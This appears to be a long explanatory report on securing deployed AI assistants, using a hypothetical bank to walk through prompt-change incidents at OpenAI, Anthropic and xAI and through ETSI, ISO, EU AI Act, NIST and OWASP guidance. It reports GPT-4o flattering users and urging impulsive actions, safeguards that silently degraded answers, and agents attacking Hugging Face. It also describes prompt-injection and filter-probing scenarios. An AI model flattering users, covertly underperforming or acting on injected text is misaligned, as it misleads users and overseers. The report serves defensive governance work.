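OpenAI's failure in April 2025 involved an update to GPT-4o that had passed through an established review. The company finished releasing it on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

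The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

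The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A small release is useful only if the fault people are worried about would make at least one measure worse. If the bank worries that its assistant will agree with customers who have misunderstood a loan, it has to count those cases, because satisfaction scores may well go up when they occur.

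By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A prompt change can be a good emergency measure because it is faster than restoring a model, but an operator under pressure still needs a second person to read the change.

OpenAI then changed its release process, committing to block releases over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be small.

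### Three overlapping changes at Anthropic

The instruction about length was the last of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April |

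Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. Users preferred the better results, so Anthropic had misjudged the trade-off even though its tests had measured it roughly correctly. A bug in the second change cleared Claude's reasoning on every turn instead of once. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

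Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to tell them from the normal variation in feedback. Staff were also partly using different versions of the software from customers. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and because an unrelated experiment hid it from most staff. An outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo supported the complaints, showing that Claude increasingly edited code without researching it first (InfoQ, 2026).

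The 3% drop shows why a test set needs to be large as well as broad. Suppose an assistant completes 70% of its test tasks before a change and 67% after it. If the bank tries each version on a different set of 200 tasks, the difference between the two results has a standard error of

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 3,800 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces this number, because some tasks are hard for both.

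Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep using ablations to measure the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model should apply only to that model, and more staff will use the public version. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial and a gradual release. These measures take time and computing power, so a smaller operator might reserve the full set of tests for changes to the model, the tools or the main prompt.

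### When the prompt leaks

Versioning and review keep a prompt correct, but its contents can still leak. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. A user may get the model to repeat it or work out many of its rules from what the assistant refuses. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list broadens this entry to "hidden context exposure", which also covers developers' instructions, policy text and the tool descriptions the model receives (SC Media, 2026).

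In one of OWASP's examples, a banking chatbot's prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker gains little by learning this number if the payment system itself rejects transfers over the limit. If only the model applies the limit, hiding the prompt does not make up for the missing check in the payment system.

The bank can go through its prompt line by line and move anything that has to stay secret or be enforced.

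| Line in the prompt | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The password for the records database | A secure store that only the tool's software can read |
| "Fraud staff may open any account" | The permission check in the records system |
| "Customers may transfer up to £5,000 a day" | The payment system, although the prompt can repeat it so that the assistant can explain it |
| "Answer in plain English" | The prompt |

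If a password has ever been in the prompt, the bank has to replace the password, because deleting the line still leaves a copy in the version history and perhaps in the logs.

Tool descriptions need the same treatment. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a scenario in which an attacker learns the names of the tools and the values they accept, but no password. The attacker can then write injections that name a real tool. SecureFlag recommends keeping roles and access requirements out of the descriptions.

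### Publishing prompts and hiding filter rules

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang calls system prompts "basically public" and argues that operators might as well publish them if they leak anyway. Publishing prompts also discourages developers from putting secrets in them and, most importantly, lets users see what the operator has told the model to do. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok during the May incident, worried about how easily the people in charge of a chatbot can manipulate its version of the truth. A public history of the prompt would make such manipulation harder to hide. Few companies offered one at the time. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies checked that had published their system prompts.

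A published prompt is only useful if it matches the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the line about political correctness that xAI blamed for the July failure did not appear in the history of its published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Willison recommended having the software publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

The main security argument against publishing prompts is that it saves attackers work. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids outside links and code execution, then writes an injection to override those instructions. This concern matters little if controls outside the model enforce the restrictions. Operators may also regard a carefully tuned prompt as a commercial asset.

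Secrecy is more useful for filter rules, because a filter is itself a control. Someone who has the bank's exact patterns and thresholds can test messages on their own computer until one passes, and the bank sees only the final attempt. Without them, the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where each blocked message leaves a record. The benefit is smaller if the bank uses a guard model that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a copy and guess the threshold.

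Anthropic took secrecy further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards could make the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without any notice to the user. Researchers objected strongly, and the company reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards must be robust because users can probe them, and that this takes time. Invisible ones, it said, can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives, and had let it release the model sooner. The company nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal.

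In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs warned that the change would lead to more false positives while the company improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. But a user who doesn't know that a filter has acted can't appeal, and may rely on an answer that was deliberately made worse.

An operator can tell users that a filter exists, what subjects it covers and when it has acted, while keeping the exact patterns and thresholds confidential. The bank could announce that its assistant blocks requests for other people's account details, and let users challenge mistakes, without publishing the list of phrases it looks for. It should still give that list to the filter's testers and ask them to use it to attack the filter. If the filter fails that test badly, its protection depends mostly on keeping the rules secret,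 and a single leak could remove that protection.

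## What do European and international standards require?

A bank that logs every tool call or tests every prompt change usually does so by choice. Standards make some practices of this kind into requirements that a customer, an auditor or a regulator can check. But following a standard is normally voluntary, and much of the content on runtime controls is advice.

### How a standard binds

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. Neither word creates a legal duty by itself, but a contract or EU law can give a standard legal effect.

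ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, numbered EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It requires an organisation that follows it to carry out due diligence on any outside provider, and recommends that the organisation ensure the provider follows the standard too. A bank could, for example, make conformity a condition of its contract with a model supplier.

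The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the EU's Official Journal then cites that standard, authorities presume that products conforming to it meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company can comply by other means, but it then has to show that they are good enough.

ETSI's EN 304 223 does not seem to have this status, as its Estonian catalogue entry lists no associated directive or regulation. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Publication or endorsement gives it the status of a national standard across Europe, but a bank that has not promised to follow it can still ignore it.

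### ETSI's baseline, control by control

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal. The standard covers generative AI but not systems that academics build only for research. According to WiredGov, it builds on the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which the government planned to update to match.

Each provision names the organisations it applies to. A "System Operator" deploys or maintains an AI system, and a "Developer" creates or adapts a model or a system. The bank is a System Operator, and probably also a Developer because it built the assistant around a rented model. Several provisions on prompts apply only to Developers, so a bank that considered itself a mere user could wrongly leave them to its supplier.

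The table sorts the main provisions on runtime controls by their wording.

| Control | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | |
| Output checks | | Evaluate whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) |
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs, and assess their risks (5.1.2-6) | |
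| API limits | Protect any API offered to outsiders against attacks on the system (5.2.2-2) | |
| Human approval | Build and verify technical measures wherever oversight serves to reduce a risk (5.1.4-3) | Make human oversight possible (5.1.4-1) |
| Logging | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | |
| Monitoring | | Analyse the logs (5.4.2-2), monitor the model's internal states (5.4.2-3) and track performance over time (5.4.2-4) |
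| Changes | Keep version control (5.2.1-2), model the threats from new settings (5.1.3-1.1) and keep an audit trail that includes prompts (5.1.2-3) | Log changes to prompts and other configuration (5.2.4-3), and be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |
| Incidents | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | Help users contain the effects of an incident (5.3.1-3) |

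None of these provisions sets a detection rate, a false positive rate or a retention period. Two operators can therefore both conform while offering very different protection.

#### Logging and monitoring

Only one of the four provisions on monitoring is a requirement. A bank could meet it by recording every tool call, even if nobody ever read the records. That would be a serious weakness, as OpenAI showed when it failed to connect its alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

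The standard also does not specify what the log must contain. It does not mention retrieved text, tool parameters or protection against tampering. But one of the reasons the provision gives for logging is to support incident investigations. If the bank's log could not show which payment reference had led the assistant to email Priya Shah's statement to a stranger, an assessor could reasonably object that the log did not serve that purpose.

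The recommendation on internal states covers probes and applies where they could help the organisation deal with security threats. A bank that rents its model would usually depend on the supplier for probes.

#### Changes to prompts and settings

Provision 5.1.2-3 of the standard requires an audit trail that covers the operation and life cycle of the system's models, datasets and prompts. A Developer could hardly document a prompt's life cycle without recording when the prompt changed, so this provision appears to make a record of prompt changes mandatory. Provision 5.2.4-3 says only that Developers "should" have an audit log of prompt changes, but it extends to any other configuration that affects how the system works, such as a model's settings.

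Suppose the bank raises the threshold of its input filter from 0.5 to 0.7. The standard requires the bank to consider the security risks of the new setting and to keep its AI assets under version control. It does not require the bank to have a second person approve the change, compare the two settings on the same test messages or release the change gradually. Under the standard, developers should repeat security testing after a "major" update, but the term is not defined, and a one-line prompt edit that looks minor can have a large effect.

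Operators must also tell users before updating a model. OpenAI's unannounced GPT-4o update in April 2025 would not have met this requirement, had it existed then. The requirement covers only models, so under it xAI could have restored the old lines in Grok's prompt without notifying anyone. A separate provision requires operators to inform users of security-relevant updates, which might include a change to a filter.

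#### Permissions and API limits

The provision on permissions is the most useful requirement for an agent, and it covers every system and data source the AI system interacts with, inside or outside the organisation. It makes least privilege, otherwise only good practice, a condition of conformity for the bank's assistant.

Provision 5.2.2-1 requires organisations only to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure APIs, models and data. The duty to put measures in place comes from provision 5.1.3-1.3, which requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, taking account of cost and their risk tolerance.

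The API requirement applies to a Developer that offers an API to external customers or collaborators. ETSI gives rate limiting as an example, so another control that stopped the same attacks would also meet the requirement. In the bank's case, the requirement applies mainly to the model supplier, because the bank's own chat page is not an API for outside developers. The chat page may still need a rate limit for the same reasons.

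#### Sanitised inputs and unfiltered outputs

ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. It requires sanitisation "when designing the model" and again when someone revises the model in response to feedback or continuous learning. Read literally, the requirement concerns the design stage and might not require a check on each customer's message.

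No provision expressly requires a filter on outputs. The standard defines guardrails as rules that "control and limit an AI system's outputs and behaviours", but the provisions mention them only once, in a list of things that Developers should document. The standard recommends evaluating outputs as part of testing, which does not check each answer before the user sees it. It does not specifically require redaction either, although it requires organisations to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

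An operator may need an output filter because it must analyse the threats to its system and apply controls to the risks it finds. Developers and operators must also ensure that the system can withstand attacks. If a bank's analysis showed that its assistant could reveal another customer's account number, the bank would have to address that risk. It could filter the answers, or run each search with the customer's own access rights so that the other account number never reached the model.

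There is a good argument for leaving this choice open. Filters hold up poorly against attackers who adapt, so a rule requiring one might lead operators to buy a weak filter and neglect permissions. The drawback is that the result depends on the operator's own analysis. If the operator overlooks a risk or judges it tolerable, no separate provision requires it to check what the system sends out.

### What the ETSI guide adds

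ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025) gives examples for each provision. The examples cover four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on a rented model, one that runs a fraud detection model, a large model provider, and a small organisation that releases an open model. ETSI published the guide for an earlier version of the standard, TS 104 223, so some of the wording it quotes is out of date. Under the earlier version, for example, organisations should monitor a model's internal states where "they feel" it would help, but the current standard omits "they feel".

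The guide's examples are not requirements, and other solutions can meet the same provisions. But the examples show how the drafters expected people to apply a vague sentence. For the provision on sanitisation, the guide covers "both training datasets and runtime inputs", and in its chatbot example the developer sanitises users' prompts to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This supports the broader reading of the requirement.

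According to the guide, organisations should follow the standard's recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. A bank that decides not to analyse its logs should therefore have a reason.

Several of the chatbot examples correspond closely to the bank's situation:

- **Permissions.** The developer lists every integration with its permissions and asks a security specialist what harm someone could do with them. It also considers what would happen if the model used them in the wrong order. This would expose the danger of an assistant that can read private records and send email.
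- **Prompts.** Only authorised staff can change the system prompt, and only through an automated release process. Administrators receive an alert when someone modifies a prompt that implements a guardrail. An alert like this might have shortened the Grok incident of May 2025.
- **Approval.** The chatbot can book an appointment by itself, because a person can cancel it afterwards. Someone has to approve a personalised offer before it goes to a customer, since a mistake could cause legal trouble.
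- **Recovery.** The developer keeps backups of its prompts and retrieval data. If the supplier's model fails or becomes unreliable, the chatbot switches to another model or, as a last resort, to scripted replies.
- **Updates.** When the developer moves to a new major version of the model, automated tests check that the guardrails still work.

The guide mentions output filters only as examples. The large model provider uses them to mask sensitive details that the model may have memorised. In another example, guardrails flag sensitive content for a human reviewer. The fraud detection company replaces exact scores with broad risk levels, which makes it harder to work out how the model decides. This would help the bank against fraudsters who test small changes to a payment, although it does not inspect the output.

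#### Two weak examples

The guide's advice on logs protects privacy but makes incidents harder to investigate. In its example, a chatbot developer keeps details such as times, session numbers and response times for a year, but avoids storing full prompts and answers unless they are anonymised or explicitly necessary for troubleshooting. In Priya Shah's case, such a log would show that a session took place and how long the answer took, but not the words that misled the assistant. The exception for troubleshooting might let the bank keep redacted text for a short period.

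The advice on drift is harder to defend. The chatbot developer takes no action on the recommendation to monitor performance over time, reasoning that nobody trains the model on its users' prompts. But a chatbot can change for other reasons, such as a supplier updating a model without changing its name. The bank should instead follow the guide's suggestion, made elsewhere, to track how many conversations need a human, because a rise can reveal a gradual decline in quality.

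#### How an assessor would test conformity

The guide does not explain how to verify that an organisation conforms. For that, the standard refers readers to TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, which WiredGov described as still in development when it reported on the new standard in January 2026. ETSI announced a separate specification, TS 104 008, that month. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes TS 104 008 as a framework for repeatedly auditing AI systems, especially those that change over time, in support of the AI Act.

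A buyer that relies on a supplier's claim of conformity should therefore agree on the tests in advance. The tests should check whether each control works, because a written policy shows only what was intended. For logging, the assessor might pick ten sessions at random and ask the supplier to reconstruct them. For permissions, the assessor could request a refund using the assistant's credentials and confirm that the payment system refuses it.

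### International standards

#### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026. According to its official scope, the standard aims to help organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI, and describes how to detect and mitigate those threats. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

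The standard is guidance, so a company can't be certified against it. Its objective is to identify "recommended measures", according to an announcement quoted in the news section of ISO27001security, a website about information security standards. An organisation could use the standard as a checklist when analysing threats under EN 304 223.

According to ISO27001security's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090* covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft, prompt injection and harmful outputs that affect other systems. It gives each about a page, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause explains how the mitigations interact with the threats and with one another, which may help operators who combine several filters. An annex links each attack to the stage of the system's life and the asset it affects.

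ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate outside attacks and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The configuration failures that affected Grok and Claude Code would fall into that gap, because they involved no outside attacker. An operator that relied only on the standard for its list of risks could spend heavily on preventing prompt injection and still let anyone on its staff edit the prompt.

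#### ISO/IEC 27091

The companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, is also guidance. It covers attacks that reveal personal data, such as recovering training data from a model or inferring whether someone's record was in it. Its measures include filtering, limiting access and pseudonymisation. ISO27001security reported in December 2025 that the text was essentially complete, that national standards bodies were due to vote on it by the end of February 2026, and that publication looked likely that year.

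#### ISO/IEC 27001, 27002 and 42001

Older standards that are not specific to AI fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 27002 describes general security controls. ISO/IEC 27001, against which organisations can be certified, lists the same controls in an annex. An organisation seeking certification assesses its risks, selects the controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out.

Four of these controls bear directly on a running AI system:

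| Control in ISO/IEC 27002 | Use in the bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Logging (8.15) | Recording requests, tool calls and filter decisions |
| Monitoring activities (8.16) | Looking for unusual behaviour and deciding how to respond |
| Data masking (8.11) | Replacing names and card numbers before text reaches the supplier or the log |
| Data leakage prevention (8.12) | Checking answers and outgoing emails for sensitive data |

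Two of these controls go further than EN 304 223. Monitoring is a separate control here, so a certified bank must do more than collect logs unless it has justified leaving monitoring out. Data leakage prevention applies to systems that handle sensitive information, including an assistant that reads customer records. It is the closest these standards come to a general requirement to check outputs, but it covers only sensitive data, so it doesn't require a bank to block an answer because it contains personal investment advice.

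ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. Its annex includes controls on monitoring AI systems in operation and recording event logs. Organisations can be certified to the standard. Certification confirms that an organisation has a working process for managing AI, but a buyer still needs test results because it does not measure how many attacks a filter catches.

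### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements on logging and cybersecurity apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. An assistant that explains charges is not on the high-risk list. Neither of the bank's two systems would therefore normally have to meet these requirements, even for its customers in Ireland. The assistant would have to meet them if the bank let it decide who gets a loan.

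#### Article 12 on logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. Under other articles, companies must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and the organisation that uses the system must monitor its operation. For high-risk systems, the law is therefore stricter than EN 304 223, which only recommends monitoring.

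The Act does not require a full copy of every conversation. The bank's earlier plan, to delete conversation text after 30 days and keep tool calls and filter decisions for a year, could satisfy Article 12 if the remaining records were enough to identify risks. They might not be enough for a system that decides on loans, because the reason for a refusal may appear only in the deleted text.

#### Article 15 on cybersecurity

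Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article does not name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist such attempts covers it because an injected instruction alters the system's outputs.

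#### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is meant to specify what this paragraph requires. CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two official standards bodies, released the draft, numbered prEN 18282, for comment in May 2026. They wrote it for high-risk systems, but other operators can use it too.

The draft takes the Act's five kinds of attack or weakness and sorts the measures against each into the same five groups. Suppose an attacker tries to make the bank's assistant reveal other customers' records. The measures might be:

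| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The search runs with the logged-in customer's access rights |
| Detect | An alarm sounds if a canary string from a fictitious record appears in an answer |
| Respond | The system suspends the session |
| Resolve | Staff correct the permission that exposed the records |
| Control | Credentials cover one customer and expire after five minutes, which limits what any later attack can reach |

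The freely available text defines only "detect" and "control", so the examples for the other three terms follow the ordinary meaning of the words. The grouping is useful for finding gaps. For example, an operator with three filters but no plan for suspending a session would have several entries under "prevent" and "detect" and none under "respond".

CEN-CENELEC defines configuration as the "parameters, system prompts, execution settings, and integration settings" that influence a model's behaviour, so prompts are part of the system that the operator has to secure. The definition is less clear about filters. A threshold on an output filter or a list of approved image sources changes what the customer receives, but arguably not how the model behaves. The safest course is to treat filter rules as configuration, whatever the final wording of the definition.

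The definition of a confidentiality attack also includes extracting system prompts. The bank can try to prevent such leaks and still follow OWASP's advice not to rely on the prompt staying secret.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a company's type of system, the draft allows the company to use another measure and justify it in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for prompt injection, which has no complete remedy, but it also means two assessors could disagree about whether the same system conforms.

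#### The parts that are not public

The free sample of the draft contains the introduction, the scope, the table of contents and the definitions up to 3.2.24. Only the paid version contains the remaining definitions, all the annexes and clauses 4 to 12, which cover the measures (clause 10), testing (clause 11) and documentation (clause 12), among other topics. An operator therefore can't tell from the free sample which measures the draft requires and which it only recommends.

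According to the table of contents, Clause 10 covers the five kinds of attack or weakness named in Article 15 in about eleven pages, with separate headings for each group of measures. Threats to generative AI, including language models, have a single clause that starts on page 35, and the next clause starts on page 36. This leaves little room for detail on prompt injection, although some measures under other headings, such as those on confidentiality attacks, will also apply to language models.

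Clause 11 has a heading on "life cycle triggers" for testing. If a configuration change is one of these triggers, even a short edit to a system prompt could require new tests. That would be much stricter than EN 304 223, which only recommends new security tests after a major update.

#### Dates and legal status

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 12 and 15 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the supporting standards were late. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates now in force.

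The draft standard entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on it, on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists the draft as "Not Harmonized" and gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. Publication alone would not change that status, because the presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal cites the standard. Until then, a company with a high-risk system can use the draft to organise its work, but it has to show compliance with Article 15 itself. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has also published non-binding guides to help companies.

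## What do NIST and OWASP recommend?

Guidance from NIST and OWASP is free and mostly voluntary. NIST takes security controls that organisations already use for other software and adapts them to AI. OWASP's volunteers start from attacks on AI systems and collect defences against each one.

### How NIST adapts its general catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for any kind of information system. It covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. US federal agencies have to use it, and many other organisations choose to.

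Each control has a requirement, which may contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it will scan for vulnerabilities. A discussion explains how to apply it. Some controls also have enhancements that strengthen or extend them. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm.

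An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system. Its writers can select controls, modify them, set the values the catalogue leaves open and add guidance, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for an April meeting, gives the reason for this approach: AI systems need largely the same controls as other software. An organisation that already has staff who run and assess SP 800-53 controls can extend their work to AI instead of building a separate programme.

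### The outline for predictive AI

The most detailed example so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) circulated for a workshop in January. It covers two uses of predictive AI, forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. To choose the controls, NIST matched the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53 and identified which of those controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have.

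The outline contains draft text for 11 controls and enhancements. Four of them bear most directly on a running system.

| Control | General version | Addition for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | People and programs get only the access their tasks need | Consider separate identities for training software, the running model and monitoring agents, and limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
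| Baseline configuration (CM-02) | Keep an up-to-date record of the agreed configuration | Include machine learning libraries, data pipelines and the model's own configuration |
| Impact analyses (CM-04) | Examine a change for security and privacy effects before making it | Examine its effect on the model's behaviour too, because a minor change can alter it significantly |
| Automated real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Use automated tools to analyse events as they happen | Look for poisoning, evasion and unusual responses that suggest someone is extracting information about the model |

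To follow the first row, the bank would give separate accounts to the software that retrains its fraud model, the service that scores payments and the monitoring agent. An attacker who took over the monitoring agent could then read its data but not change the training set.

NIST's text on impact analyses is stricter in spirit than the European standard EN 304 223, which recommends new security tests only after a "major" update. The failures at xAI and Anthropic support NIST's view, because a few lines of a prompt were enough to cause them.

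Each of the 11 entries adds to a control's discussion, and none changes its requirement. The entry on vulnerability scanning also specifies when to scan, which the control leaves blank: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An organisation using the overlay would have almost the same formal duties as before. The new text would mainly affect how its staff and assessors interpret those duties.

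Another 48 controls and enhancements appear in the outline by name only. They include event logging, control of configuration changes, input validation and output filtering, which are among the most important for a deployed system. Until NIST writes the text, an operator has to adapt these controls itself. The bank could do so along these lines:

| Control | General version | Possible version for the bank |
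|---|---|---|
| Event logging (AU-02) | Decide which events to log, and explain why they are enough for an investigation | Log retrieved records, filter decisions and tool calls, so that staff can trace an email back to the text that prompted it |
| Configuration change control (CM-03) | Review, approve and record changes | Apply this to system prompts, filter rules, thresholds and model versions |
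| Input validation (SI-10) | Check that inputs are valid | Check that amounts and dates sent to the fraud model fall within permitted ranges, and inspect retrieved text as well as customers' messages |
| Output filtering (SI-15) | Check that a program's output matches what the organisation expects | Check replies for other customers' data, and tool calls against their schema |

Adapting old controls can also carry over their assumptions. For an enhancement on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline suggests parsing inputs for system-level commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That is reasonable for a fraud model, whose inputs are mostly numbers and dates. It would work badly for the bank's assistant, because any ordinary sentence can act as a command to a language model, so the generative AI overlay will need different advice.

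The overlay also assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and the moderate baseline in place. Assuming the moderate baseline would exclude many small companies that use AI, and NIST has said it will revisit that assumption.

### The state of the overlays

NIST plans five volumes: an introduction to the method, then one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the first two volumes to April to June 2026, and the completion of the series to 2027, if resources allow.

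The project changed its name from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September tells US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their old names, so finding the overlays may require searching for both. The renamed page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed all five use cases as "proposed", and its newest document was the January outline. NIST appears not to have released a public draft of any volume by early December.

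The bank therefore has no NIST overlay for its assistant. It would need the generative AI volume for the chat and the agent volume for the email tool. NIST designed the overlays to be combined.

NIST is also revising the attack taxonomy that the overlays draw on. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The January outline refers to attacks by their numbers in the 2025 edition, so NIST will probably have to update some of those references.

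### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organised around the outcomes a security programme should achieve, whereas an overlay adapts individual controls. The outcomes come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that lists 106 of them under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile adds considerations about AI to the outcomes where they apply. NIST released it as a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, in December 2025.

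The draft considers every outcome from three angles: protecting an organisation's own AI systems (Secure), using AI for security work (Defend) and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). Under each angle, an outcome has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Outcomes with priority 3 are still important but less urgent.

These are some of the ratings under Secure:

| Outcome | Priority | Advice for AI systems |
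|---|---|---|
| Manage identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | 1 | Give AI systems their own identities, so that staff can trace their actions |
| Authenticate users, services and hardware (PR.AA-03) | 3 | Follow standard practice |
| Manage and enforce permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | Give AI systems separate permissions, limited to those their role needs |
| Train staff in security (PR.AT-01) | 1 | Cover model limitations, hostile inputs and drift |
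| Maintain incident response plans (ID.IM-04) | 3 | Plan to reduce the model's access, find the problem in the logs and restore a stable version |

The ratings for access make sense for the bank. Customers log in to an AI assistant much as they log in to anything else, so authentication needs little change. But an agent with an email tool needs new rules, because it acts on a customer's behalf and may follow someone else's instructions.

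The rating of 3 for incident plans is harder to accept, because operators of agents need a response plan more urgently than that suggests. OpenAI received useful alerts weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face but did not act on them effectively. The advice itself is good, and it depends on monitoring and configuration records. Staff need logs to find the fault, and they can return to a stable state only if the organisation has kept earlier versions of the code, the model and perhaps its data.

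Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the priorities are subjective, based on observation and expert judgement. NIST may soon remove them. In the April slides, it lists four options, including refining the three levels and adding a fourth, and marks removing the priorities as its preferred one. It reasons that the ratings could quickly become outdated and that those under Defend are ambiguous, since a high rating might reflect either an opportunity to use AI or a risk in doing so. But a small company facing 106 outcomes needs to know where to start, and even a rough rating would help.

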